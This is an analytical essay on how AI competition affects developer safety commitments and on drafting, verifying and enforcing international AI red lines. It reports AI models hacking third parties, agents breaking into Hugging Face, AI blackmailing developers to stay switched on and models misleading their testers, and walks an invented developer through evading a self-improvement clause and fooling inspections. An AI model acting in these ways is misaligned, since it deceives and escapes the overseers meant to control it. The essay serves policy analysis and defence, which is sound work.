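Outside its own documents, Anthropic emphasized competition. It told Business Insider that it faced "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. Semafor reports that one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense if "competitors are blazing ahead".

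If Anthropic had no rivals, the biology tests would be just as ambiguous and RAND's highest security standard just as far out of reach, so the old policy would still have run into trouble. But Anthropic could have kept its promise to pause by waiting for better tests and better security. Competition made it harder to wait, which explains well why the company gave up that promise, but not why its thresholds were so hard to apply.

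Critics see the change as a matter of trust. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Even if the change was justified, other developers now have less reason to rely on such a promise when it becomes hard to keep.

Later amendments strengthened oversight in one way and weakened it in another. In late April Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports. In July it stopped guaranteeing that all staff with regular clearance could read completely unredacted reports, and instead guaranteed access to at least 200 employees. The company cited its growth and the sensitivity of some information. These reasons are plausible and have no obvious link to a rival, but the change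 means fewer people can spot a mistake.

### Delays that no policy required

Anthropic slowed down nine months after giving up its promise to pause. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues for laws to control the pace of AI and describes voluntary steps the company has taken. Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on capabilities to alignment and related projects, as *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports. The company has also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

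Amodei called six weeks "very substantial". *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which he wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead over an American competitor, but only about a fifth of a seven-month lead over a Chinese one. By this measure, the delay sets Anthropic back much more in its race with OpenAI than it sets the United States back in its race with China.

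This is good evidence that a leading company still had some safety space, or at least believed it did. It also shows that an assessor who looked only at promises could be badly wrong, because between February and November 2026 Anthropic's promises became weaker while its precautions in some respects became stronger. But outsiders can't easily check a delay measured against a company's private schedule, and Anthropic can end a voluntary delay whenever it likes. How much the delay hurts its position will become clearer once it and its competitors have released their next models.

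In an earlier example, in July, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused training on new models after their models hacked third parties, and largely resumed once they had strengthened their internal safeguards. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) describes these pauses and notes that neither company later adopted a formal pause. Because both had stopped, neither can have fallen far behind the other.

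Competition can also improve safety. Within months of Anthropic's first scaling policy in 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones. Anthropic says that it introduced stricter safeguards against chemical and biological weapons in May 2025 and that the burden on its operations was reasonable. Amodei says that recruitment spreads good practice. When new employees choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become more interested in it. He says that customers sometimes have a similar effect, which makes sense because a business that gives an AI agent access to its accounts will pay for one that follows instructions.

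Amodei clearly stands to gain from this argument, and he concedes that a leading AI company also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's example encourages others to race to superintelligence as well as to improve their safety. If even the best company's precautions are inadequate, as he believes, the safety improvements don't justify the added racing.

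### Objections and resignations

Mills spoke to more than two dozen sources for Axios's November 2026 report on Anthropic and OpenAI. The sources said that many employees no longer believed their companies' most powerful internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models. Employees with direct knowledge of the models feared that executives would put profits before safety.

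The report describes what employees feared executives would do next. It is not evidence that companies were overruling their staff, because the models in question were unreleased and the companies were holding them back. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us". Anonymous sources who agree to talk to a reporter are also unlikely to be a random sample of the staff.

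The companies themselves have better data. Anthropic's scaling policy lets staff report possible violations anonymously, and the board receives quarterly updates on those reports. If every frontier developer published how many complaints it received and upheld, an assessor could see whether complaints rose before hurried releases. A low number could mean that staff were satisfied or that they were afraid to complain. Open letters may show little about conflict between staff and management. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed one in 2026 that called for government help in pacing AI development, but OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it.

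Resignations are more visible. Researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter that month. By early October, David Robinson had left OpenAI, where he had led the writing of its safety reports. He called the company's culture "broken," and OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when needed, according to the news site Digital Market Reports.

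The two departures matter because of what the two people knew. Someone who writes a company's safety reports knows what they include and leave out, and has given up a good job to complain. But two departures are almost no evidence of how much safety work the companies can do. Anthropic's transfer of more than 100 people to alignment and related work would outweigh dozens of resignations, at least in numbers. Bad management can also break a company's culture, even without competition. An assessor should therefore ask people who leave for specific cases, including which test the company cut short, who decided, and whether anyone mentioned a competitor's release date.

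### What officials say and do

On September 8, 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected the idea of a pause in AI development, saying, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." In June he had already called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" in AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). At a September event hosted by the conservative news site Breitbart, he said that if China pulled away in AI, "nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026).

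Taken literally, the remark about pausing describes a stag hunt, in which the United States would hold back if China did. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, says it could mean either that Chinese cooperation would change the American position or that the position would stay the same whatever China did. Trump's conduct later that month gave some support to the second reading. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he agreed with Xi to set up an alert system for AI incidents but was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

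Bessent's position was less rigid than the famous quotation. Nine days after his remark about China, a Talk Radio 1190 headline, *Treasury Sec. Scott Bessent Says AI Companies Can "Stop Any Time"* (2026), suggested that he left the choice to the companies. In October he criticized "alarmism" about AI but agreed that safe development and more cooperation with China were desirable, according to International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026). By November he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release.

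The administration's earlier actions are the strongest evidence against taking the remark at face value. A June 2 executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, as the legal publication Lawfare described it in October. That month the administration also used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for several weeks, and OpenAI agreed to a limited release of GPT-5.6. The Center for American Progress calls the result a secret, de facto licensing system.

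The framework exempts Chinese open-weight models. The administration had considered acting against those models, but American technology companies objected. Washington therefore restricted its own developers more tightly than their Chinese competitors, which shows that it still had a choice despite competition with China. That competition may explain why these measures lasted weeks and not months. Because the framework is secret, outsiders cannot tell how much testing it requires or whether the government has ever weakened a condition to protect the American lead.

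A government can also reduce safety space as a customer. In February 2026 the Defense Department demanded that Anthropic let the military use its models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, the department moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued in March.

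The department might well have made the same demand if China had no advanced AI, since armed forces generally dislike a supplier that limits how they use its products. Competition among American companies mattered more directly, because a customer with several suppliers can do without one. OpenAI announced an agreement with the department within hours of Trump's order. It said the agreement contained similar limits, so this was not a clear case of one company undercutting another's safety rules. Anthropic was still penalized for holding out, and other developers could see that.

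### Simulations and ratings

Real cases can't show what would have happened without the rival, but simulations are one way to explore this. In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise, participants play governments and AI companies as the technology advances. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on facilitators' experience running 43 games over four years. It concludes that races were destabilizing and that international cooperation was crucial for avoiding catastrophe. Players often reached international agreements but had trouble making them robust.

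The games can show how an agreement might fail. They are weak evidence of how often real governments would neglect safety, because their findings come from facilitators' observations and the designers built the competition into the rules. The two-player experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han was much simpler, but it did measure individual choices.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, grades leading developers in its AI Safety Index. The grades help to compare companies at one moment, but they are less reliable for spotting a trend, because the institute revises its criteria between editions and a company's grade can change when its conduct has not. To track a trend, an assessor should record a few measures, such as how long a developer waits before using a new model internally, in the same way for every major model. Comparing models launched just after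 a competitor's release with models launched in quieter months would then give some idea of how much of any decline is due to competition.

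## Writing a red line that can be tested

Anthropic gave up its promise to pause partly because its quick tests could no longer show that a model was safely below a threshold. Governments drafting a red line face the same difficulty, and they also have to expect a rival to look for loopholes. They have to choose what to forbid, whom to bind, what measurement shows that someone has reached the line, and how far short of the danger to set it.

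### What to forbid

The most familiar red lines forbid people from using an AI system in a particular way, such as letting it decide to launch nuclear weapons. Diplomats know how to write these bans because the laws of war also regulate human conduct, and banning a use leaves companies free to do research. But such bans do little about loss of control, because in that case nobody chose the forbidden use.

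A line can instead forbid a behavior, something the system does whether or not anyone told it to. The World Economic Forum (2025) gives unauthorized self-replication and breaking into computer systems as examples. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, suggested another in September 2026. He told the Human Rights Council that AI is "too powerful" if it "escapes its testing environment" or blackmails its developers to stay switched on (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). Applying such a line doesn't require a forecast, but it may come too late. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face two months before Türk spoke.

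A capability line applies earlier, once tests show that a system could do the dangerous thing, which leaves time to act before release. But the skill needed to find a software flaw also helps to repair it, so the line may forbid something useful. Test results also depend on how hard the testers try, and developers run many of the tests themselves. According to the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), companies may underestimate risks, deliberately or not, to stay below a threshold.

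Governments can also restrict a development activity, such as training a model with more than a certain amount of computing power. Large training runs are easier to see from outside than capabilities, because they need large data centers. But as developers learn to get the same capability from less computing power, a fixed limit lets more dangerous models through. Another such restriction is an outright ban on systems that update their own weights while running, which gained support when 76 experts met in London in December 2025 to discuss red lines (The Future Society, *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, 2026).

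For military decisions, the natural red line is a ban on a use, since the danger lies in what a commander hands over to software. For loss of control, it makes more sense for the red line to combine a capability with an activity. The parties can test for the capability to learn when the danger is getting close, and the activity is something specific they can stop.

### Whom to bind

Many proposed red lines begin with "No AI system should". An AI system cannot sign an agreement or pay a fine, so this wording leaves it unclear who has broken the rule. Suppose a Chinese company runs an American open-weight model, and the model copies itself onto servers in Singapore. The American developer, the Chinese company and the server owner could each blame one of the others.

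In an agreement between governments, each government should be responsible for every developer on its territory. That covers the dozens of Chinese developers without requiring each to sign. The agreement should also cover military and intelligence laboratories, because rivals fear those projects most. The experts in London expected governments and companies to invoke national security and to claim that superficial human oversight was enough.

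A red line for open-weight models needs to include a duty that applies before publication. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer cannot recall them, and a government has nobody in particular to hold responsible for what the copies do.

### The measurement and the margin

A threshold is the measurable condition that shows a red line has been reached. Developers often use thresholds more loosely. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, published by the OECD, describes them as points above which a developer needs additional safeguards. A developer that reaches a red line has to stop, which gives it a stronger reason to dispute the measurement than if it only had to add safeguards. Outsiders should therefore be able to take the measurement themselves.

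The threshold also has to sit well below the danger, because tests miss things, models improve between tests, and governments take time to respond. A rough formula for where to put it is

T = D / (k × 2^((t + r)/d))

Here D is the level at which the capability becomes dangerous, and k is the factor by which tests understate the capability. t is the time between tests, r is the time needed to respond, and d is the time the capability takes to double.

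In an invented example, the parties measure an AI system by the longest task it can complete, counted in hours of skilled human work, and believe the danger begins at 160 hours. Capability doubles every four months, and tests understate it by a factor of 1.5. Testers check every three months and a response takes one month, so capability can double before the response is complete. The threshold should therefore be 160 / (1.5 × 2), or about 53 hours. If capability instead doubles every two months, the threshold falls to about 27 hours, even though the assumed danger point is still 160 hours.

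A wide margin rules out useful work and gives each state more reason to leave the agreement. More frequent testing allows a narrower margin. In the original case, weekly tests would raise the threshold from 53 hours to about 86. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* proposes also using incidents to adjust the margin. If a model causes a near miss while it is still below the threshold, the margin was too small.

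### Simple lines, and the gaps in them

If the threshold is 53 hours, a state whose system reaches 54 hours can correctly say that the difference is trivial, and no formula can remove this weakness.

The economist Thomas Schelling explained why some limits hold better than others. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he described asking people where and when they would meet someone in New York if the two could not communicate beforehand. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Schelling called such an answer a focal point because it stands out and each person expects the other to notice it too.

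Rivals can settle on limits without negotiating them. Schelling's example in *Arms and Influence* (1966) is poison gas, which the main armies in Europe refrained from using against each other on the battlefield in the Second World War. "No gas" is a rule that both sides understand, whereas "some gas" leaves open how much, where and under what circumstances. All-or-nothing lines tend to last longer because any breach is obvious to both sides and, after a breach, the next stopping point is hard to find.

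The political scientist Dan Altman found that states often make gains by exploiting gaps in an adversary's red line without openly defying it. Lines are vulnerable when they are arbitrary, imprecise, incomplete or hard to verify. His *Advancing without Attacking* (2018) discusses the Berlin crisis of 1948–49, in which each side looked for the most it could do without firing first. The Soviet Union closed the land routes into West Berlin but did not attack the Western garrisons. The United States and Britain flew supplies over the blockade rather than force a convoy through it.

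Schelling's argument favors a short rule and Altman's favors a detailed one, but a treaty can have both. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans all toxic chemicals except for permitted purposes, so a new poison is covered even if nobody has listed it. Its schedules name particular chemicals for declaration and inspection. An AI agreement could state a rule that a president can repeat from memory and leave the numbers to an annex that experts update.

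### What scientists have proposed

In March 2024, AI scientists including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao met in Beijing for the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) names the Safe AI Forum as host, in partnership with the Beijing Academy of AI. The result was IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), with five lines:

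| What no AI system should do | What kind of line it is | Where a test would run into trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance | Capability | An agent that can read its own weights can already copy the file |
| Take actions to unduly increase its power | Behavior | People will disagree about "unduly" |
| Substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction | Capability | The comparison could be with an expert, a search engine or last year's model |
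| Be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious losses | Capability | "Serious" needs a figure, and testers cannot cause real losses to check |
| Be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about the other four | Capability | A system that can do this may also be able to hide it |

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) leaves out the words "be able to" when it quotes the first line in its introduction. The omission changes the rule from forbidding anyone to have a system that could copy itself to forbidding only the copying. The original rule is far more demanding, and many current agents would probably break it.

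The scientists acknowledged that their red lines were unfinished. They called for methods to make the lines operational before there was a meaningful risk of crossing them, and they wanted developers to carry the burden of proof. They also asked governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds, but gave no numbers for them.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the UN in September 2025, urges governments to agree on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people and 90 organizations support it. The French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society manage the campaign, which offers examples of red lines but endorses none of them.

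One of those examples would forbid systems that people cannot immediately terminate after losing control of them. Read literally, it rules out every powerful open-weight model, because nobody can switch off all the downloaded copies. Z.ai, which publishes such models, signed the Call. Signatories do not necessarily accept the examples, but the problem would come up early in a negotiation.

By early December 2026, governments had reached no such agreement, and they will almost certainly miss the deadline. The organizers' own plan was more modest than their demand. Even if it had fully succeeded, treaty negotiations would not have started until after the end of the year. They hoped that states would endorse initial lines at the India summit in February and define a fuller set in Geneva in July. A UN resolution or a joint statement by ministers would then open the way to negotiations by the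 end of the year.

### What the two presidents have agreed

The statement by Biden and Xi in November 2024 is much closer to one of Schelling's focal points. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Biden's national security adviser said that the two countries had never made this statement before. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that an official Chinese summary repeated the point.

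The line is short and allows no exceptions, but it covers only the decision to use the weapons. An AI system could still interpret the radar data, conclude that an attack was under way and recommend a response to a leader with a few minutes to decide. The *Global Call* lists a ban on delegating "critical command-and-control decisions" as something the two countries have already agreed, but the text they agreed is narrower. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, also went further than the presidents when he warned in November 2026 that integrating AI with nuclear command, control and communications was "a recipe for catastrophe", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

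Trump and Xi reached a broader understanding in Shenzhen in November 2026. The public account of it comes from Treasury Secretary Bessent, who spoke to CNBC on November 20. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said both leaders accepted the term in September.

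In the same sentence, Bessent said that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and he later said that no major operation should be "launched without a human being involved". These are three different rules. A rule covering "any military decisions" would include software that schedules fuel deliveries, and neither army is likely to assign a person to every one of those decisions. Limiting the rule to "major" actions would exempt fuel scheduling but might also exempt a drone strike on a single vehicle. A rule about launching an operation leaves open what AI may do once the operation has begun.

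"Involved" is also weaker than "control", the word Biden and Xi used. An officer who approves a list of 200 targets in ten minutes is involved but may not be in control. The London experts called this rubber-stamping and thought it would always be hard to detect. The term "super intelligence" leaves another gap, because a state could argue that its targeting software doesn't qualify. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that, eight days after Bessent's interview, neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

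States at the UN have spent years debating the same words in talks on autonomous weapons. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that covers landmines and blinding lasers. States decide by consensus, so a single state can block a text. A group of government experts had until the treaty's review conference in November 2026 to draft elements of a possible agreement. Guterres asked in 2023 for a binding treaty by 2026. On November 24, 2026, he was still calling on states to begin negotiating one.

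### The hard case: AI that speeds up AI research

"No gas" worked as a red line because armies could fight without using any gas. AI systems already write most of the leading companies' code and do a growing share of their research, so a ban on using AI to improve AI would stop the industry. Any red line would have to allow some of this work and prohibit the rest, and Schelling would expect a line like that to be hard to hold.

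Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers about this in August and September 2025, after inviting 182 people. Seven worked at frontier companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They were split on whether red lines were a good response, and even supporters saw problems with putting them into practice.

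The main difficulty, as one forecasting researcher put it, is that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger behind it. A score of 80 percent on a set of research tasks, for example, is easy to check, but a model might reach it without being able to accelerate its own development, or fall short and accelerate it anyway. "Autonomous self-improvement" describes the danger much better, but two honest inspectors could disagree about whether it had happened.

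Almost all the researchers favored more transparency, and five clearly preferred it to fixed thresholds. One wanted mandatory reporting so that governments could decide as events unfolded. Another, from a frontier company, thought that any threshold set now might look silly later. The group was small and self-selected, and gave these views before the acceleration of 2026. A red line would also require reporting, since governments need the data to see whether anyone has reached the threshold.

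Participants familiar with Chinese AI research described widespread skepticism in China about runaway self-improvement, but Chinese officials may take it more seriously. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes TC260, the country's main standards body for cybersecurity and AI, as writing that AI "has demonstrated a self-accelerating trend", including recursive self-improvement. Negotiators could at least start from that wording.

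The 2025 version of Anthropic's scaling policy set its highest threshold for AI-accelerated research at two years of progress in one year, based on the average pace from early 2018 to early 2024. The company measured progress in effective training compute, which combines computing power with better algorithms. It estimated the average pace at about 35-fold a year, so two years' worth was 35 × 35, or roughly a thousandfold. Either observed or projected growth of that size would meet the threshold.

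On November 5, 2026, the independent evaluator METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR, which had access to internal data, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought AI help with research probably explained most of the speed-up. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

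METR's "twice as fast" and the doubling in the 2025 policy measure different things and use different starting periods, so METR's estimate alone could not settle whether Anthropic had crossed the 2025 threshold. A clause that specifies only "twice the normal rate of progress" would invite the same dispute. It needs to name the quantity, the baseline period and the person who does the measuring.

Counting expected progress builds in a margin by letting a company act before the acceleration arrives. But nobody outside the company can test an expectation, and a less cautious developer with the same data could say that it expected nothing unusual. Anthropic deserves some credit for choosing the stricter reading of its own rule. Rivals should treat a measurement as sufficient reason to act and a forecast as an additional one.

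### A clause, and how to evade it

Suppose two governments want to turn "no uncontrolled self-improvement" into a rule. They decide that "uncontrolled" means that no person approved the change, which gives them an all-or-nothing test. They also run experiments in which they plant errors in proposed changes, and find that a reviewer starts to miss them at about 40 changes a day. They set the limit at half of that. These numbers are invented. The clause is a single sentence in five parts:

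| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Actor | Each government will ensure that no developer on its territory, including its own agencies, |
| Activity | trains or updates a frontier model using a change that an AI system proposed, |
| Measurement | unless the training log shows that a named employee approved the change beforehand |
| Margin | and approved no more than 20 such changes that day, |
| Exception | except to repair a security flaw that someone is exploiting, in which case an employee must review the change within 48 hours. |

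Halden, the invented American developer from the earlier example, wants to keep its pace without openly breaking the rule. The easiest way is to have employees log the AI's ideas as their own. Nobody can reliably prove who thought of an idea, so the drafters should delete "that an AI system proposed" from the rule and require approval for every change.

Halden then bundles 3,000 changes into one package called "optimizer update" and has one employee approve it. The annex therefore needs to define a change, perhaps as the smallest alteration that the developer could test separately. Halden responds by hiring 500 reviewers, who together can approve 10,000 changes a day. Each reviewer stays within the limit, but nobody understands what the changes do in combination. Inspectors could keep planting errors and suspend reviewers who approve them. They could also require one senior employee to explain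 the combined changes in writing before each large training run.

Next, Halden moves the work to a subsidiary in another country. The clause covers only developers on a government's territory, so the drafters need to add any project that a domestic company controls or pays for abroad. Halden can also let its AI freely improve a small model that does not count as a frontier model, then use that model's answers to train the large one. The rule therefore also has to cover any model that produces training data or code for a frontier model.

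The emergency exception could also be abused. A company with a large network can nearly always find a flaw that someone is exploiting, so Halden could declare an emergency every week. It would help to limit emergencies to, say, three a year and notify the other government of each one, but that government would still need a way to check compliance.

Halden's last option is to obey the clause. Its reviewers read every change carefully and approve the good ones, and the AI's proposals are so good that the company makes three years of progress in one. People remain in charge of each step, but progress is still too fast for anyone else to prepare. The drafters could add a second threshold that requires the governments to meet when progress reaches twice an agreed baseline. Applying it would require the kind of evidence that METR saw at Anthropic. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most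 informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers go faster.

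## Verifying a red line and responding to a breach

Halden, or the government responsible for it, will keep to such a clause only if it expects a breach to leave it worse off. Inspections have to be better when a violator stands to gain more.

Let G be a state's gain from a secret violation, C its loss if other states catch it, and p the chance that they do. Breaking the rule is worth (1 − p)G − pC to that state, which is negative when

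p > G/(G + C)

Suppose the penalty C is 30. If a violation is worth 10 to the violator, a detection chance above 25 percent is enough to deter it. If it is worth 100, the chance must exceed 77 percent. Fairly weak inspections are therefore enough for a red line that nobody gains much by crossing, but a line against building the most powerful AI system in the world needs very good inspections or a very large penalty.

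In the formula, a state that is caught loses its gain, so others have to catch it before the gain is secure. Suppose inspectors have a 20 percent chance each month of noticing a forbidden project that takes T months to secure the gain. The chance that they notice in time is 1 − 0.8^T, which is 93 percent for a year-long project, 74 percent for a six-month project and 49 percent for a three-month one. With G at 100, these inspections would deter only the year-long project. The other government also needs time to respond, and if it takes three months to act, a nine-month project is as hard to deter as a six-month one.

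False alarms also weaken deterrence. If inspectors wrongly accuse a compliant state 10 percent of the time and it suffers the same penalty as a violator, it still loses 3 on average. The detection chance needed to deter the smaller violation then rises from 25 to 32.5 percent.

### What inspectors could look at

Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check how a state uses its AI chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) works backward from three goals: locating chips, ruling out large training runs and confirming that tests of a model are genuine. Both focus on chips because frontier training needs thousands of them and few companies can make them.

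| Method | Rules it can check | Readiness | Secrets at risk | How it could miss a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors count chips and install cameras | Limits on the number and location of chips | Usable now, if states grant access | Size and layout of data centers | A state hides chips before the first count |
| Chips report their location | Limits on where chips may go | Needs chips that resist tampering | Little beyond a rough location | Someone extracts a chip's secret key and fakes its location |
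| Chips log what they run | Most rules on training and testing | Needs years of development | Models, data and code, if the security fails | The chip's supplier has built in a hidden flaw |
| Network taps record data passing between chips | Whether a data center ran only the work it declared | Needs development, but could fit existing chips | Models, data and code | A developer disguises forbidden work |
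| Power meters, combined with re-running declared work | Limits on training | Needs development and computers that both sides trust | Models, data and code from the re-run work | Fake work passes the re-run |
| Limits on data flowing into and out of small groups of chips | Bans on large training runs | Needs minor changes to existing technology | Little, since inspectors need no code | New training methods need less data flow |
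| Whistleblowers and staff interviews | Almost any rule | Usable now | Whatever staff reveal | Few people know, and they keep quiet |
| Spying | Almost any rule | In use now | Whatever spies can steal | The project stays hidden, or other states doubt the evidence |
| Tests inside secure hardware | Required safety tests | Basic versions soon, but perhaps not secure against states | Little, if the hardware is secure | Testers receive the wrong model, or the test misses the danger |

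In the power-meter method, a data center keeps a register of every job its chips run. Inspectors rerun parts of randomly chosen jobs on a computer that both sides trust. If the results match the register, the inspectors add up the chip-hours it accounts for and compare the total with the chip-hours available, using power readings as a check. The developer then has to show that the hours missing from the register are too few for a violation.

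That last step is difficult when the limit on training is low, because the records must be very exact. A data center with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the register accounts for 96 percent of them, the sum of the missing hours is still large. An H100 running at half its peak speed does about 10^15 low-precision operations a second, so the missing 4 percent is enough for about 10^24 operations. That is a small fraction of what a frontier model needs, but it is the limit in the draft treaty discussed below.

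Random checks are more encouraging. If inspectors re-run 5 percent of jobs and a developer has disguised its violation as 30 ordinary ones, the chance of re-running at least one of them is 1 − 0.95^30, or 79 percent, just above the 77 percent needed when G is 100. This assumes that a re-run always exposes a disguised job, but Baker and colleagues list testing for code and data designed to fool such checks as an unsolved research problem.

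Several mediocre methods can also add up to a good one. If three methods each have a 40 percent chance of catching a violation and fail independently, together they will catch it 78 percent of the time. Whistleblowers, interviews and human spies all require someone who knows about the project and is willing to talk, so a state that frightens its engineers could defeat all three at once.

These staff-based methods are also the closest to ready. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the chip-based and sensor-based methods until research makes substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart think one type of tamper-resistant device, fitted beside existing chips, could be ready in less than two years, but that the vast majority of methods need years of work. They remain hopeful because physical access can often replace missing technology. For example, if inspectors can visit a data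 center, the chips there don't need to report their own location.

But giving inspectors access could expose AI secrets, which rivals already suspect each other of stealing. An inspector who can see enough to identify a training run may see something worth copying. A state can also refuse to let inspectors in. Baker and colleagues suggest treating refusal as a violation of procedure and presuming that the state has something to hide, as nuclear inspectors do.

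Inspecting declared data centers doesn't reveal undeclared ones. To find those, Scher and Thiergart favor tracking chips from the factory over searching for secret buildings, partly because developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites. Tracking works best for new chips. For chips already sold, inspectors have to rely on records, spies and the owners' honesty.

### Which red lines governments could check

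Applied to the red lines that scientists and governments have proposed, these methods give an uneven result:

| Red line | Can another state check it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing the weights of a model that fails an agreed test | Now | Anyone can download the model and test it |
| Moving chips out of a declared data center | Now, with access | Inspectors can count and film them |
| Training a model with more than a set amount of computing power | With development | Inspectors need reliable registers and a way to find hidden chips |
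| Releasing a model before it passes a required test | With development | Testers have to confirm that they have the right model |
| Training a model on changes that no employee approved | With development | Inspectors need proof that nobody altered the log |
| Letting AI decide to use nuclear weapons | No | The software is secret and operators can change it quickly |
| Conducting a major military operation without human involvement | No | From outside, a human decision looks the same as a machine's |
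| Small experiments in self-improvement | No | They use too few chips to stand out |
| Having a model that can consistently mislead its testers | No | The model may pass the test by misleading the testers |

Publishing a model's weights is almost certain to be detected, but too late to help. A requirement to test models before publication would be more useful, but it is one of the rules that still need development.

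A red line that nobody can check may still hold if a state gains little by crossing it. Few leaders want to hand AI their own power to start a nuclear war, so the gain, G, is small, and even a slight chance of exposure by a defector may be enough to deter them. The line on military operations is weaker, because a commander whose software reacts faster than the enemy's officers gains a real advantage, and nobody outside the command may know the line was crossed.

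Some red lines that look impossible to check become easier to verify if negotiators redefine them in terms of something physical. Inspectors can't observe "uncontrolled self-improvement", but they could eventually check whether a large data center ran only the training jobs in its register. This substitute rule misses small experiments and may forbid harmless large ones. Baker and colleagues distinguish proving that a developer followed a technical rule from proving that the rule prevents the danger.

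### From a private question to force

When a reading looks wrong, a government needs something to do between ignoring it and threatening war. A ladder of responses sets out the steps in advance:

| Response | When to use it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Private query | An unexplained reading | Warns a guilty state to hide evidence |
| Consultation between experts | The answer doesn't explain the reading | Gives a guilty state time |
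| Joint investigation | The experts still disagree | Exposes secrets |
| Suspension of benefits | A breach is likely, or a state refuses an investigation | Gives the state less reason to remain in the agreement |
| Sanctions | A confirmed breach continues | Act slowly and also hurt the states that impose them |
| Force | A confirmed breach threatens imminent catastrophe and nothing else can stop it | May start a war |

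Suppose Chinese inspectors find the 4 percent gap at one of Halden's data centers. Beijing asks Washington about it privately, and Halden says its logging software crashed for a day. A one-day crash would explain a gap of only 3.3 percent of the month, so experts from both sides meet and ask for the cooling records. Those show heavy use of the chips on two other nights. A joint team then needs to see what the chips were running.

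During the investigation, Halden may still be training the model. The governments should therefore agree beforehand to pause any suspected run and have inspectors seal its files until the investigation ends. A false alarm would then delay an honest developer by a few weeks. Since a rival could make accusations just to slow a competitor down, each side might be allowed to request only two such pauses a year without strong evidence.

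Suspending benefits works only if the agreement provides some. If it gives members access to advanced chips or shared safety research, the other members can withhold these from a violator without breaking their own promises. Sanctions do more damage but take months to have an effect, and some states will evade them. They probably can't stop a violation that gives a state an advantage in three months, though they can still punish the state for it.

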